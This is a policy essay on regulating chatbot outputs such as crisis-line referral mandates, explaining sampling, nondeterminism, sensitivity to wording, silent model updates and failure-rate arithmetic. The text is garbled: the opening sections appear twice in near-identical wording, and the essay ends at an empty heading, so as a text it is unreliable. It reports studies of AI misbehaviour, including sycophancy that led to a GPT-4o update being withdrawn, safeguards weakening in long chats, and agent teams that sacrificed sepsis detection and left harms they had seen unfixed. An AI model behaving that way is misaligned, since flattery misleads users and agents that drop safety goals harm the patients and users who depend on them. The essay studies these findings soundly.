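# Regulating language model behaviour without prescribing outputs

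## Output rules, language models and the main kinds of regulation

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how the text will continue. Chatbots run on language models, and since 2025 a growing number of US states have passed laws on how chatbots must behave, especially with children. Much of that legislation governs what firms test, record or publish. Some of it sets output rules, which are legal requirements that a system must, or must never, produce a stated kind of text. An output rule applies to every answer the system gives.

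The simplest crisis-referral rule requires a chatbot to refer any user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. By September 2026 twelve states had enacted some version of this duty for companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The statutes generally qualify the duty. New York's, for example, requires a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation and for referring the user when it is detected (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, 2025). Absolute wording does appear in drafts. A Washington State bill would have required a protocol that prevents the generation of content encouraging self-harm, but the enacted law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent it, according to Mayer Brown's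 (2026) summary.

Lawmakers mostly explain these laws by the harm they want to stop. When California enacted SB 1119, a child-safety law for companion chatbots, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan spoke of a youth mental health crisis, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Lawmakers say less about why they would choose an output rule to stop that harm, but probably one attraction is that a parent and an engineer will read the rule the same way. Such a rule is also quick to write, and even quicker to copy. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* by Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), a model text from three advocacy groups, reuses language from existing laws and bills where possible, and state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot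 Legislation Tracker* (2026). Enforcement looks simple too, because someone can check a transcript for the hotline number. California's first companion chatbot law, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), lets an injured user claim at least $1,000 per violation, which only works if a court can count violations.

All of this is true of one transcript. The trouble starts with how the transcript comes about.

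### How a language model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the software shows the model an incomplete sequence of tokens and has it predict the next one. According to *SB 1119* (2026), a briefing for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, when the prediction is wrong, the software adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections, and tries again. After enough repetitions, the weights encode many patterns of human writing.

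To answer a user, the system then runs a loop:

1. It converts everything in the conversation so far into tokens.
2. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens of thousands of entries or more.
3. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.
4. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This step is called sampling.
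5. It adds the token to the text and goes back to step 2, until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

The formula in step 3 contains a setting called temperature, $T$. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens. To simplify, suppose a user has written something despairing and only three next tokens are possible, with invented scores of 4, 3 and 1.

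| What the next token begins | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A referral to a crisis line | 4 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| A question back to the user | 3 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| A change of subject | 1 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

The model and the user's message are the same in every column, but the worst continuation goes from rare to fairly common. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the top-scoring token instead of selecting one at random, although commercial systems at that setting still sometimes return different text. Removing the random selection doesn't make the answer right, because if the top-scoring continuation is the change of subject, the user gets it every time.

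A real answer takes hundreds of these draws, each depending on the ones before. No line of code in the loop checks for suicidal thoughts and prints a phone number. Any tendency the model has to offer a referral is spread across its weights, and the most anyone can state is the probability that its answer to an exact conversation will contain one.

That probability depends on all the text that precedes the answer. Slight changes in a user's wording elicit different responses, as Coglianese and Crum (2025) note in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, a chapter on how to regulate AI systems that serve many purposes. The operator, the firm that offers the chatbot to users, also adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's words and that most users don't see. An operator can write there that the chatbot must always give the crisis line number. The model processes this instruction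 as more tokens, so it shifts the probabilities, often a lot, but doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will give the number.

The developer, the firm that trains the model, can change the model itself and may also be the operator. After the first round of training, developers train the model further on sample answers and human ratings to make it more helpful and less dangerous. This can raise the referral rate, but it can also have side effects. According to the Assembly committee's briefing, sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, comes from this stage. When a developer replaces the weights or an operator rewrites the system prompt, earlier test results no longer describe the current product.

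An operator can also bypass the model by using a separate program that scans each incoming message and displays a fixed notice with the hotline number when it detects suicidal content. This guarantees the wording of the notice, but the detector is usually a statistical model too, and it will miss some oblique messages and flag some song lyrics. The errors now occur in detection, where they are probably easier to measure.

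### Means and ends, narrow and broad

Arguments about regulation get tangled because people use the same labels for different things. In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, writing about high-hazard industries, offered a grid to sort them out in *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*. It rests on two distinctions. A regulation can command a means (install this valve) or an end (keep emissions below this level). And it can target one contributor to a problem, which the committee calls "micro", or the ultimate problem itself, which it calls "macro". "Narrow" and "broad" do the same job in plainer words. Applied to suicide risk and chatbots, the grid looks like this:

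| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Design mandate: run a specified type of detector on every message | Performance standard: miss no more than a stated share of referrals |
| Broad | Management duty: assess the risk of self-harm among users, plan controls, carry them out, keep records | General duty or liability: take reasonable care to avoid harm, or pay for the harm that follows |

According to the committee, each cell has strengths and weaknesses. Design mandates are clear and easy to inspect, but they are only indirectly connected to the harm that motivates the law, and they leave a firm little room to use a better method. Performance standards let the firm choose its method, but compliance can be hard to monitor. Management duties, or management-based regulation, suit problems whose outcomes are hard to measure, provided the regulator has staff who can tell a serious plan from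 a poor one. General duties and liability address the harm directly, but a firm may not believe an accident will happen to it, and bankruptcy limits what it can pay.

Output rules belong in the narrow, ends-based cell, next to performance standards. The referral rule concerns one pathway to harm and requires a result, but it lets the operator choose how to achieve it, whether by system prompt, further training or a separate detector. The bare rule has a stricter threshold than an ordinary performance standard, such as a sulphur dioxide limit that allows some emissions, because it permits no missed referrals in any conversation.

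One could object that a referral is a means, since the committee lists installing a hazard warning sign as a narrow means, and a hotline number on a screen looks much like a warning sign. I think the classification depends on whether the firm can simply do what is required.

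## Output rules, language models and the main kinds of regulation

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots run on language models, and since 2025 a growing number of US states have passed laws on how chatbots must behave, especially with children. Much of that legislation governs what firms test, record or publish. Some of it sets output rules, which are legal requirements that a system produce, or never produce, a stated kind of text. An output rule applies to every answer.

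In its simplest form, the crisis referral rule requires a chatbot to refer any user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. By September 2026, twelve states had enacted some version of this duty for companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The statutes generally qualify the duty. New York's requires a protocol that takes "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation and sends a referral on detection (*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, Public.Law, 2025). Absolute wording does appear in drafts. A bill before the Washington State Legislature would have required a protocol that prevents the generation of content encouraging self-harm, but the enacted law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent it (Mayer Brown,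 2026).

Lawmakers mostly explain these laws by the harm they want to stop. When California enacted SB 1119, a child-safety law for companion chatbots, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan spoke of a youth mental health crisis, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. They say less about why they chose output rules, but clarity is probably one attraction, since a parent and an engineer will read such a rule the same way. Output rules are also quick to write and even quicker to copy. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* by Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), a model text from three advocacy groups, borrows language from existing laws and bills wherever it can, and state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*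 (2026). Enforcement looks simple too, because someone can check a transcript for the hotline number. California's 2025 companion chatbot law, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), lets an injured person claim at least $1,000 per violation, which only works if a court can count violations.

All of this holds for one transcript. The trouble starts with how the transcript comes about.

### How a language model produces an answer

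A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the software shows the model an incomplete sequence of tokens and has it predict the next one. According to *SB 1119* (2026), a briefing for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, when the prediction is wrong, the software adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections in the network, and tries again. After enough repetitions, the weights encode many patterns of human writing.

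To answer a user, the system then runs a loop:

1. It converts everything in the conversation so far into tokens.
2. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens of thousands of entries or more.
3. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.
4. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The name for this step is sampling.
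5. It adds the token to the text and goes back to step 2, until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

The formula in step 3 contains a setting called temperature, $T$. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high temperature spreads it out. In an unrealistically simple example, suppose a user has written something despairing and only three next tokens are possible, with invented scores of 4, 3 and 1.

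| What the next token begins | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A referral to a crisis line | 4 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| A question back to the user | 3 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| A change of subject | 1 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

The worst continuation goes from rare to fairly common across the columns, even though the model and the user's message stay the same. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the top-scoring token with no random draw, although commercial systems at that setting still occasionally return different text. The answer can still be wrong, because if the top-scoring continuation is the change of subject, the user gets it every time.

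A real answer can take hundreds of these draws, each depending on the ones before. No line of code in the loop checks for suicidal thoughts and prints a phone number. Any tendency to offer a referral lies somewhere in the model's weights, and the most anyone can state is the probability that the answer to an exact conversation will contain one.

That probability depends on all the text that precedes the answer. Slight changes in a user's wording elicit different responses, as Coglianese and Crum (2025) note in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, a chapter on how to regulate AI systems that serve many purposes. The operator, the firm that offers the chatbot, also adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's words and that most users never see. An operator can use it to instruct the chatbot to always give the crisis line number. The model processes this instruction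 as more tokens, so it shifts the probabilities, often a lot, without guaranteeing the result.

The developer, the firm that trains the model, has deeper access and may also be the operator. After the first round of training, developers train the model further on sample answers and human ratings to make it more helpful and less dangerous. This can raise the referral rate, but it can also have side effects. The Assembly committee's briefing traces sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, to this stage. When a developer later replaces the weights or an operator rewrites the system prompt, earlier test results no longer describe the current product.

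An operator can also bypass the model with a separate program that scans each incoming message and displays a fixed notice with the hotline number when it detects suicidal content. The wording of the notice then never varies, but the detection is still fallible. The detector is usually a statistical model too, and it will miss some oblique messages and flag some song lyrics. The errors now occur in detection, where they are probably easier to measure.

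### Means and ends, narrow and broad

Arguments about regulation get tangled because people use the same labels for different things. In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, writing about high-hazard industries, offered a grid to sort them out in *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*. It rests on two distinctions. A regulation can command a means (install this valve) or an end (keep emissions below this level). And it can target one contributor to a problem, which the committee calls "micro", or the ultimate problem itself, which it calls "macro". "Narrow" and "broad" do the same job in plainer words. Applied to suicide risk and chatbots, the grid looks like this:

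| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Design mandate: run a specified type of detector on every message | Performance standard: miss no more than a stated share of referrals |
| Broad | Management duty: assess the risk of self-harm among users, plan controls, carry them out, keep records | General duty or liability: take reasonable care to avoid harm, or pay for the harm that follows |

The committee describes strengths and weaknesses for each kind of regulation. Design mandates give clear instructions that inspectors can easily check, but the actions they require are far removed from the harm the law is meant to prevent, and they leave a firm little room to use a better method. Performance standards let the firm choose its method, but compliance can be hard to monitor. Management duties, or management-based regulation, suit problems whose outcomes are hard to measure, provided the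 regulator has staff who can judge a firm's plans. General duties and liability target the harm directly, but a firm may not believe the accident will happen to it, and bankruptcy limits what it can pay.

Output rules belong in the narrow, ends-based cell, next to performance standards. The referral rule concerns one pathway to harm and requires a result, but the operator can choose how to achieve it, whether by system prompt, further training or a separate detector. The bare referral rule differs from an ordinary performance standard in its threshold, because it permits no missed referrals in any conversation, while a limit on sulphur dioxide permits some emissions.

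Whether a required hotline referral counts as a means depends on whether the firm can carry it out directly. A permanent notice at the bottom of the chat window is like the hazard warning sign whose installation the committee lists as a narrow means, so a duty to show it is a design mandate. But if the referral must appear in reply to the right message, a model or detector has to identify that message correctly, and the operator can only make this likely.

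How output rules are classified matters because "prescriptive" is used in different senses. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) treats it as a synonym for command-and-control regulation, meaning specific orders backed by penalties, which clearly covers output rules. Coglianese and Crum follow the more common scholarly usage and reserve the word for design mandates. Its use in politics is looser still. According to the Assembly committee's account, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to "overly prescriptive" obligations in SB 1119, though much of that bill consisted of risk assessments, audits and similar management duties.

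The claim that prescriptive regulation can't work for AI fits some kinds of prescriptive regulation better than others. Coglianese and Crum argue that regulators will never know enough to tell developers how to build or train a model, that no single design suits every model, and that the technology keeps changing. Most of this doesn't apply to the referral rule. A legislator can demand a referral without knowing anything about neural networks, and the demand still applies when the model changes. The argument does apply in one respect, because somebody has to foresee each situation that calls for a fixed response, and people bring an enormous range of situations to chatbots. Coglianese and Crum's doubts about performance standards fit output rules better, since they concern whether a regulator can define the problem in advance and test for compliance. An output rule is as easy to read as a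 design mandate, but a regulator checking whether a firm complies across all its conversations faces the same monitoring problem as with a performance standard.

### Three meanings of "standard"

A broad legal standard is a general duty, such as "reasonable care", whose content a court settles when it judges a case. Washington's change from "prevent" to "reasonable measures to prevent" introduced such a standard. Lawyers contrast standards with rules, whose content is fixed beforehand, and much of the debate over the two is about when to do the work of deciding that content.

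A performance standard sets a measurable result that a system must reach and leaves the method to the firm. It includes a number, or at least a test that the system can pass or fail.

A technical standard is a detailed specification by a standards body or expert group, which a law may recognise as a way to comply. Clark and Hadfield give the example of California, which requires car repair shops that service air conditioning to own refrigerant identification equipment that meets a Society of Automotive Engineers specification. A technical standard has no fixed place in the grid, because it can contain a design requirement, a performance threshold or a management procedure. One kind of rule can also sit inside another. For example, a statute might require reasonable care and name a technical standard as one way to show it, and that standard might set a maximum failure rate.

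### Who checks, and when

The grid sorts legal demands by their content. Several other instruments determine who checks on a firm, who pays, and when, and legislators tend to combine them. For example, *SB 1119* (2026, GovBuddy's copy) requires a risk assessment before the release of any new or substantially modified companion chatbot, which is a management duty, and a default one-hour limit on a child's continuous session, which is a design mandate. It also requires an audit, which is a check of a system or firm against stated criteria by someone other than the team responsible.

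Disclosure is a duty to tell users or the public something. Coglianese and Crum distinguish disclosing that an AI system is present from disclosing how well it performs. An incident report describes a particular failure, and SB 1119 requires operators to run a channel for receiving such reports from outsiders. Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, either because of carelessness (negligence) or regardless of care (strict liability). Insurance moves that cost to an insurer in return for a premium, and the insurer may set conditions or charge risky firms more.

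A licence is permission that a firm must hold before it offers a product. Clark and Hadfield propose a scheme of licensed private regulators. The government would set the outcomes and supervise the regulators, which would compete to sell oversight that AI firms must buy. A staged trial releases a system to a limited group of users under observation and widens access if the results are satisfactory.

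### A running example

Suppose a companion chatbot has 200,000 conversations a month in which it should give a crisis referral. The figure is invented, but it is large enough that even a small percentage of those conversations involves many people.

The failure rate is the share of relevant conversations in which a model does something it should not do, or omits something it should do. Here the relevant conversations are the 200,000 each month, and a failure is a missing referral. A chatbot with a failure rate of 1% misses 2,000 referrals a month, and one with a rate of 0.01% misses about 20. The second is a hundred times safer on this measure, but under the bare output rule both operators break the law every month. To have even a 50% chance of a month with no misses, a chatbot would need a failure rate $q$ that satisfies $(1-q)^{200{,}000} = 0.5$, assuming that failures are independent.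 That is about one miss in 289,000 conversations.

An outsider would struggle to tell which of the two products they were looking at. Senate Bill No. 243 requires California operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they issued. They don't have to report how many they should have issued.

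## Why the same model gives different outputs

A chatbot's failure rate is an average over many different conversations, and it can change, although the calculations so far have treated it as one fixed number. Two people can get different answers to the same message, a user can get a different answer by rephrasing a message, and an operator can change the answers overnight without renaming the product. An operator can remove some of this variation fairly easily but can barely reduce the rest.

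### Randomness

A repeated question will sometimes get a different answer because of sampling. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this affects refusals by sending 876 harmful requests to four small open models. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds (numbers that determine the sequence of random draws) at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

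The responses varied mostly on borderline requests. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. By that measure, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the requests about self-harm were. This is only weak evidence that a model would make crisis referrals consistently, because there were only 15 self-harm requests, and refusing a harmful request is a different task from noticing that a user is in distress.

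Between 5% and 12% of Larsen's requests still changed label at a temperature of zero, which removes the random draw. Some of those changes were errors by the judging model, and the rest probably came from the way computers add numbers.

Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round as they go, so the order of an addition can change its result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model scores possible next tokens by adding up many numbers. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips split up those sums. The scores therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server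 is. Usually this doesn't change the output, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, their order can switch. The model may then choose a different token, and every later token is based on the changed text.

To measure the effect, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the routines so that the order of the sums no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

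SGLang, an open-source program for running models, adopted that fix the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips also affect the output, especially for reasoning models. These models write out long workings before they answer, so an early rounding difference can grow into a different line of reasoning.

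Making a model's outputs repeatable doesn't necessarily lower its failure rate, because it can repeat the same wrong answer. It does help with evidence, though. If an operator kept the full conversation, the exact model version and the settings, an inspector could rerun a disputed exchange on matching equipment and get the same text.

Without that, a few tries reveal little about any one prompt. If a prompt produces a failure with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ independent tries is

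$$P(\text{no failure}) = (1-p)^N$$

A model that fails on a prompt 1% of the time will pass a five-try test of that prompt about 95% of the time. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 risky prompts through Gemma 3n E4B, a small Google model, first five times each and then 150 times. The share of unsafe responses was 0.63% in both rounds, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 84 to 290. Five tries per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate of unsafe responses, but they missed most of the prompts that could produce one.

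Short tests can mislead a buyer or regulator who is comparing products. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), several models that looked about equally safe in a short test had markedly different failure rates when the same prompts were run repeatedly.

### Wording

Two people in the same distress won't type the same words. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, states that leading language models shift between refusing and complying at rates of 5% to 20% after minor changes of phrasing. It cites *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), but that paper's finding is narrower.

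Stanovsky and colleagues tested 11 open models with roughly 7 billion to 70 billion weights, none of them a leading commercial system. They produced 20 versions of the prompt for each of 160 harmful requests, keeping the request the same and changing details of the surrounding instructions, such as capital letters and punctuation. For most models, the overall safety score was at least 5 percentage points higher with the best version than with the worst. Only Mixtral 8x7B had a gap of 20 points or more. In one case, Llama 3 8B refused to list suicide methods when the prompt began "I am in need of assistance", but listed them when it began "I need assistance with a task".

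The gap in scores could understate the effect of wording, because a request that flips towards refusal cancels out one that flips towards compliance. It could also overstate the effect, because some of the gap may be randomness. The study collected 35,200 responses, which works out at one per model for each version of each request. The researchers ran significance tests, and typically about a quarter of the pairs they compared differed by more than chance would explain. Wording clearly mattered for these models, but "5% to 20%" is a poor guide to how much it matters for the best models of late 2026.

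*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence, though on simple puzzles instead of safety. The researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers ran every question six times on 18 models and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but their estimated rate of getting all 16 right averaged 85.8%.

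These numbers come from harder conditions than everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong and gave the models no system prompt or tools. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In the text-only groups, the best nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the 16-answer test.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, got 97.8% of single tries right. It got 16 in a row right 92.4% of the time. If each try were independent, that figure would be only $0.978^{16}$, or about 70%, but its mistakes clustered on particular questions. On a typical question it was either right every time or wrong every time, so its chance of at least one correct answer in four tries (97.9%) was almost the same as its chance of four correct answers (97.5%). For the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, those two figures were 83.6% and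 52.6%.

On this test at least, the best model shows little randomness, and most of its remaining inconsistency comes from sensitivity to the exact question. Sometimes many models share this sensitivity. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, even though reviewers had checked the puzzles for ambiguity. That variant had 78 failed runs, while the other three had 11 combined. A developer can reproduce this kind of failure and perhaps repair it, but it is hard to find the wording that causes it before a user does, because the variants look equally easy to a person.

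### Context

When a user has been talking to a companion chatbot for weeks, their latest message may be a very small part of the text that the model processes. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions. In its example, the chatbot correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. A tester who sends one despairing message in a new conversation won't see this failure.

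Changing the system prompt can change a model's answers for every user at once, without retraining. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three occasions in 2025 when a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the xAI chatbot on the social network X. The explanation was a rogue employee in two cases and a bad update in the other.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) compares general-purpose models with older systems built for one prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. An evaluator of the loan system knows the task, the range of inputs and the right answers in past cases, and another evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, and an operator's prompts or further training can change how well it performs even on what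 seems to be the same job. A developer's good test result for the model on its own is therefore weak evidence about a companion chatbot that someone else builds on it.

A model that can use tools to send messages, edit files or book meetings is usually called an agent, and whether its text does harm depends partly on where it puts that text. In one task in *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a manager asks an agent to book a meeting about putting an employee on a formal improvement plan. A calendar entry that states the purpose would be accurate and polite, but the whole company could read it. The same sentence would harm nobody in a private reply to the manager, so a rule about wording alone couldn't separate the two cases.

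Li and colleagues gave four agents 110 office tasks of this sort, with five attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra avoided harm on all five attempts in 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 in 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 9.1%. DeepSeek V4-Pro avoided harm at least once in 51.8% of the tasks, so in more than 40% of them the same agent with the same request was sometimes safe and sometimes harmful. The researchers built the benchmark from tasks that another model had already failed, so the failure rates in an ordinary office should be lower.

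*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents working as a team can act less safely than a single agent running on the same model. In one experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the experiment measured which goal the agents would sacrifice.

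The program written by a team of nine Claude Mythos Preview agents had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the program written by one agent. Mythos Preview was the most capable model in the study, and two less capable models had gaps of only about 1 and 5 points. On another task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. An operator couldn't have predicted either result by testing the model alone.

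Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. The agents mostly kept to their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a harm they had seen. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for about 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though they explained the recommender results less well. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole system and have the coordinator write a safety specification. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help.

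All the models in that study came from Anthropic, and a team of coding agents is very different from a companion chatbot. Still, an operator might use one model to talk, another to manage memories and a third to check for danger, and all three could miss a duty such as crisis referral.

### Updates

A developer or operator can also modify or replace the system without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the June version was less willing to answer sensitive questions. GPT-3.5 improved on the prime-number task over the same period. Both models are now obsolete, but a regulator's test of GPT-4 in March would have been out of date by June.

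A better-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its checks before release had not included a specific test for sycophancy.

Most changes attract less attention. Chauvin and colleagues devised a cheap way to look for them. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a very short prompt to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which other software uses a model. They recorded the probabilities of the leading candidates for the first token of the reply and looked for shifts larger than the usual fluctuation. They found 37 likely changes across 29 of the endpoints. At GPT-4.1 prices, monitoring one endpoint hourly would cost about 14 cents a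 year.

A regulator could use this method to decide when to retest a model, but not for much more. The method can't tell whether a model was retrained or moved to a new type of chip, and a shift in the reply to one short prompt doesn't show that a chatbot now treats suicidal users differently. The method also needs an endpoint that returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them.

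The same product name can refer to different models over time. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" continuously from May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). All nine developers examined in the paper offered dated or numbered versions, which operators could choose to avoid unexpected changes. Only two published a central list of which dated version each general name currently stood for, and none gave outsiders a way to verify that users were getting the model described in its safety documents. Even when the model version is fixed, a firm can still change the system prompt, the safety filters or the rules that send different messages to different models.

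### From a failure rate to a number of violations

The companion chatbot in the running example has $N = 200{,}000$ conversations a month that call for a crisis referral. If it misses a share $p$ of them on average, the expected number of violations is

$$E = Np$$

If a model should make 200,000 referrals a month and fails 0.1% of the time, it will miss an average of 200 a month. If the misses are independent, most months will have between about 170 and 230. The chance of a month with no misses is $(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the failure rate and $N$ is the number of referrals the model should make that month. For small $p$, this is very close to $e^{-Np}$.

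| Failure rate | Expected misses per month | Chance of a month with none | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.2 | 81.9% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 98.0% | 78.7% |

If the chatbot fails once in a million conversations, the operator has about an 82% chance of complying with the bare output rule for a given month, but only a 9% chance of complying for a year. The operator would need a failure rate of about one in 47 million for a 95% chance of complying all year. If ten chatbots each handled as many conversations and failed once in a million, the chance that none of them missed a referral in a given month would be 13.5%.

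Whether failures are independent does not affect their expected number, but it does affect the chance of a month without any. Random sampling produces roughly independent failures, while a bad update produces a burst of them. Suppose a chatbot works perfectly except that, in one month out of a hundred, a faulty update blocks 10% of its referrals. It misses 20,000 referrals in that month and none in the other 99, which is still an average of 200 a month. An inspector who checked one random month would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

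### Will better models make the problem go away?

The optimistic case is serious because reliability is improving fast. On the 16-answer test by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%. The human volunteers correctly answered about 91% of the questions they tried, which is below the best models' single-try scores. If a chatbot's failure rate on crisis referrals fell to one in ten million, the operator in the example would expect about one miss every four years, and an absolute rule would be only a small burden.

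No measurements so far show that models are near that level. Even the 169,728 responses that Kelly and colleagues collected across all their model runs are far too few to detect a one-in-a-million failure, and deciding how many tests would be enough is a separate problem for performance standards. The figures also leave out deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which would raise the failure rate.

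Operators also give better models harder tasks. A chatbot may become extremely reliable at answering questions, but by then its operator may have given it a memory, a calendar and other agents to work with. The results from Li and colleagues and Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that reliability in a simple conversation doesn't necessarily carry over to these settings. On the sepsis task, the most capable model had the widest gap between team and single agent.

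Disagreement between reviewers also limits what a very low failure rate can mean. When three people independently reviewed agents' conduct for Li and colleagues, each pair agreed 93.3% of the time on average. Anyone can check whether a transcript contains a hotline number, but people will disagree about whether an oblique or joking message expressed suicidal thoughts. If reviewers disagreed about just 1% of the 200,000 monthly conversations in the example, 2,000 would be in dispute, and it would make little sense to say that the chatbot failed in exactly one.

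Fixed software around the model seems more promising for the simplest duties. An operator can stay on one dated model version, run it with repeatable arithmetic, and test again before changing anything. To provide the hotline number, the operator can also rely on a permanent notice or a separate detector. If the model misses 1% of the conversations that need a referral, and the detector independently misses 1%, only 0.01% are missed by both, or 20 a month instead of 2,000. In practice, the two will tend to miss the same indirect messages. If the detector misses 30% of the conversations that the model missed, 600 a month still go without a referral.

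This works because a referral has a fixed form that ordinary software can insert. But a filter enforcing a ban on encouraging self-harm has to judge the meaning of each answer in its context, because encouragement can be a single sentence or a tone that builds up over weeks. The filter will make mistakes of its own.

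## What happens when laws specify outputs

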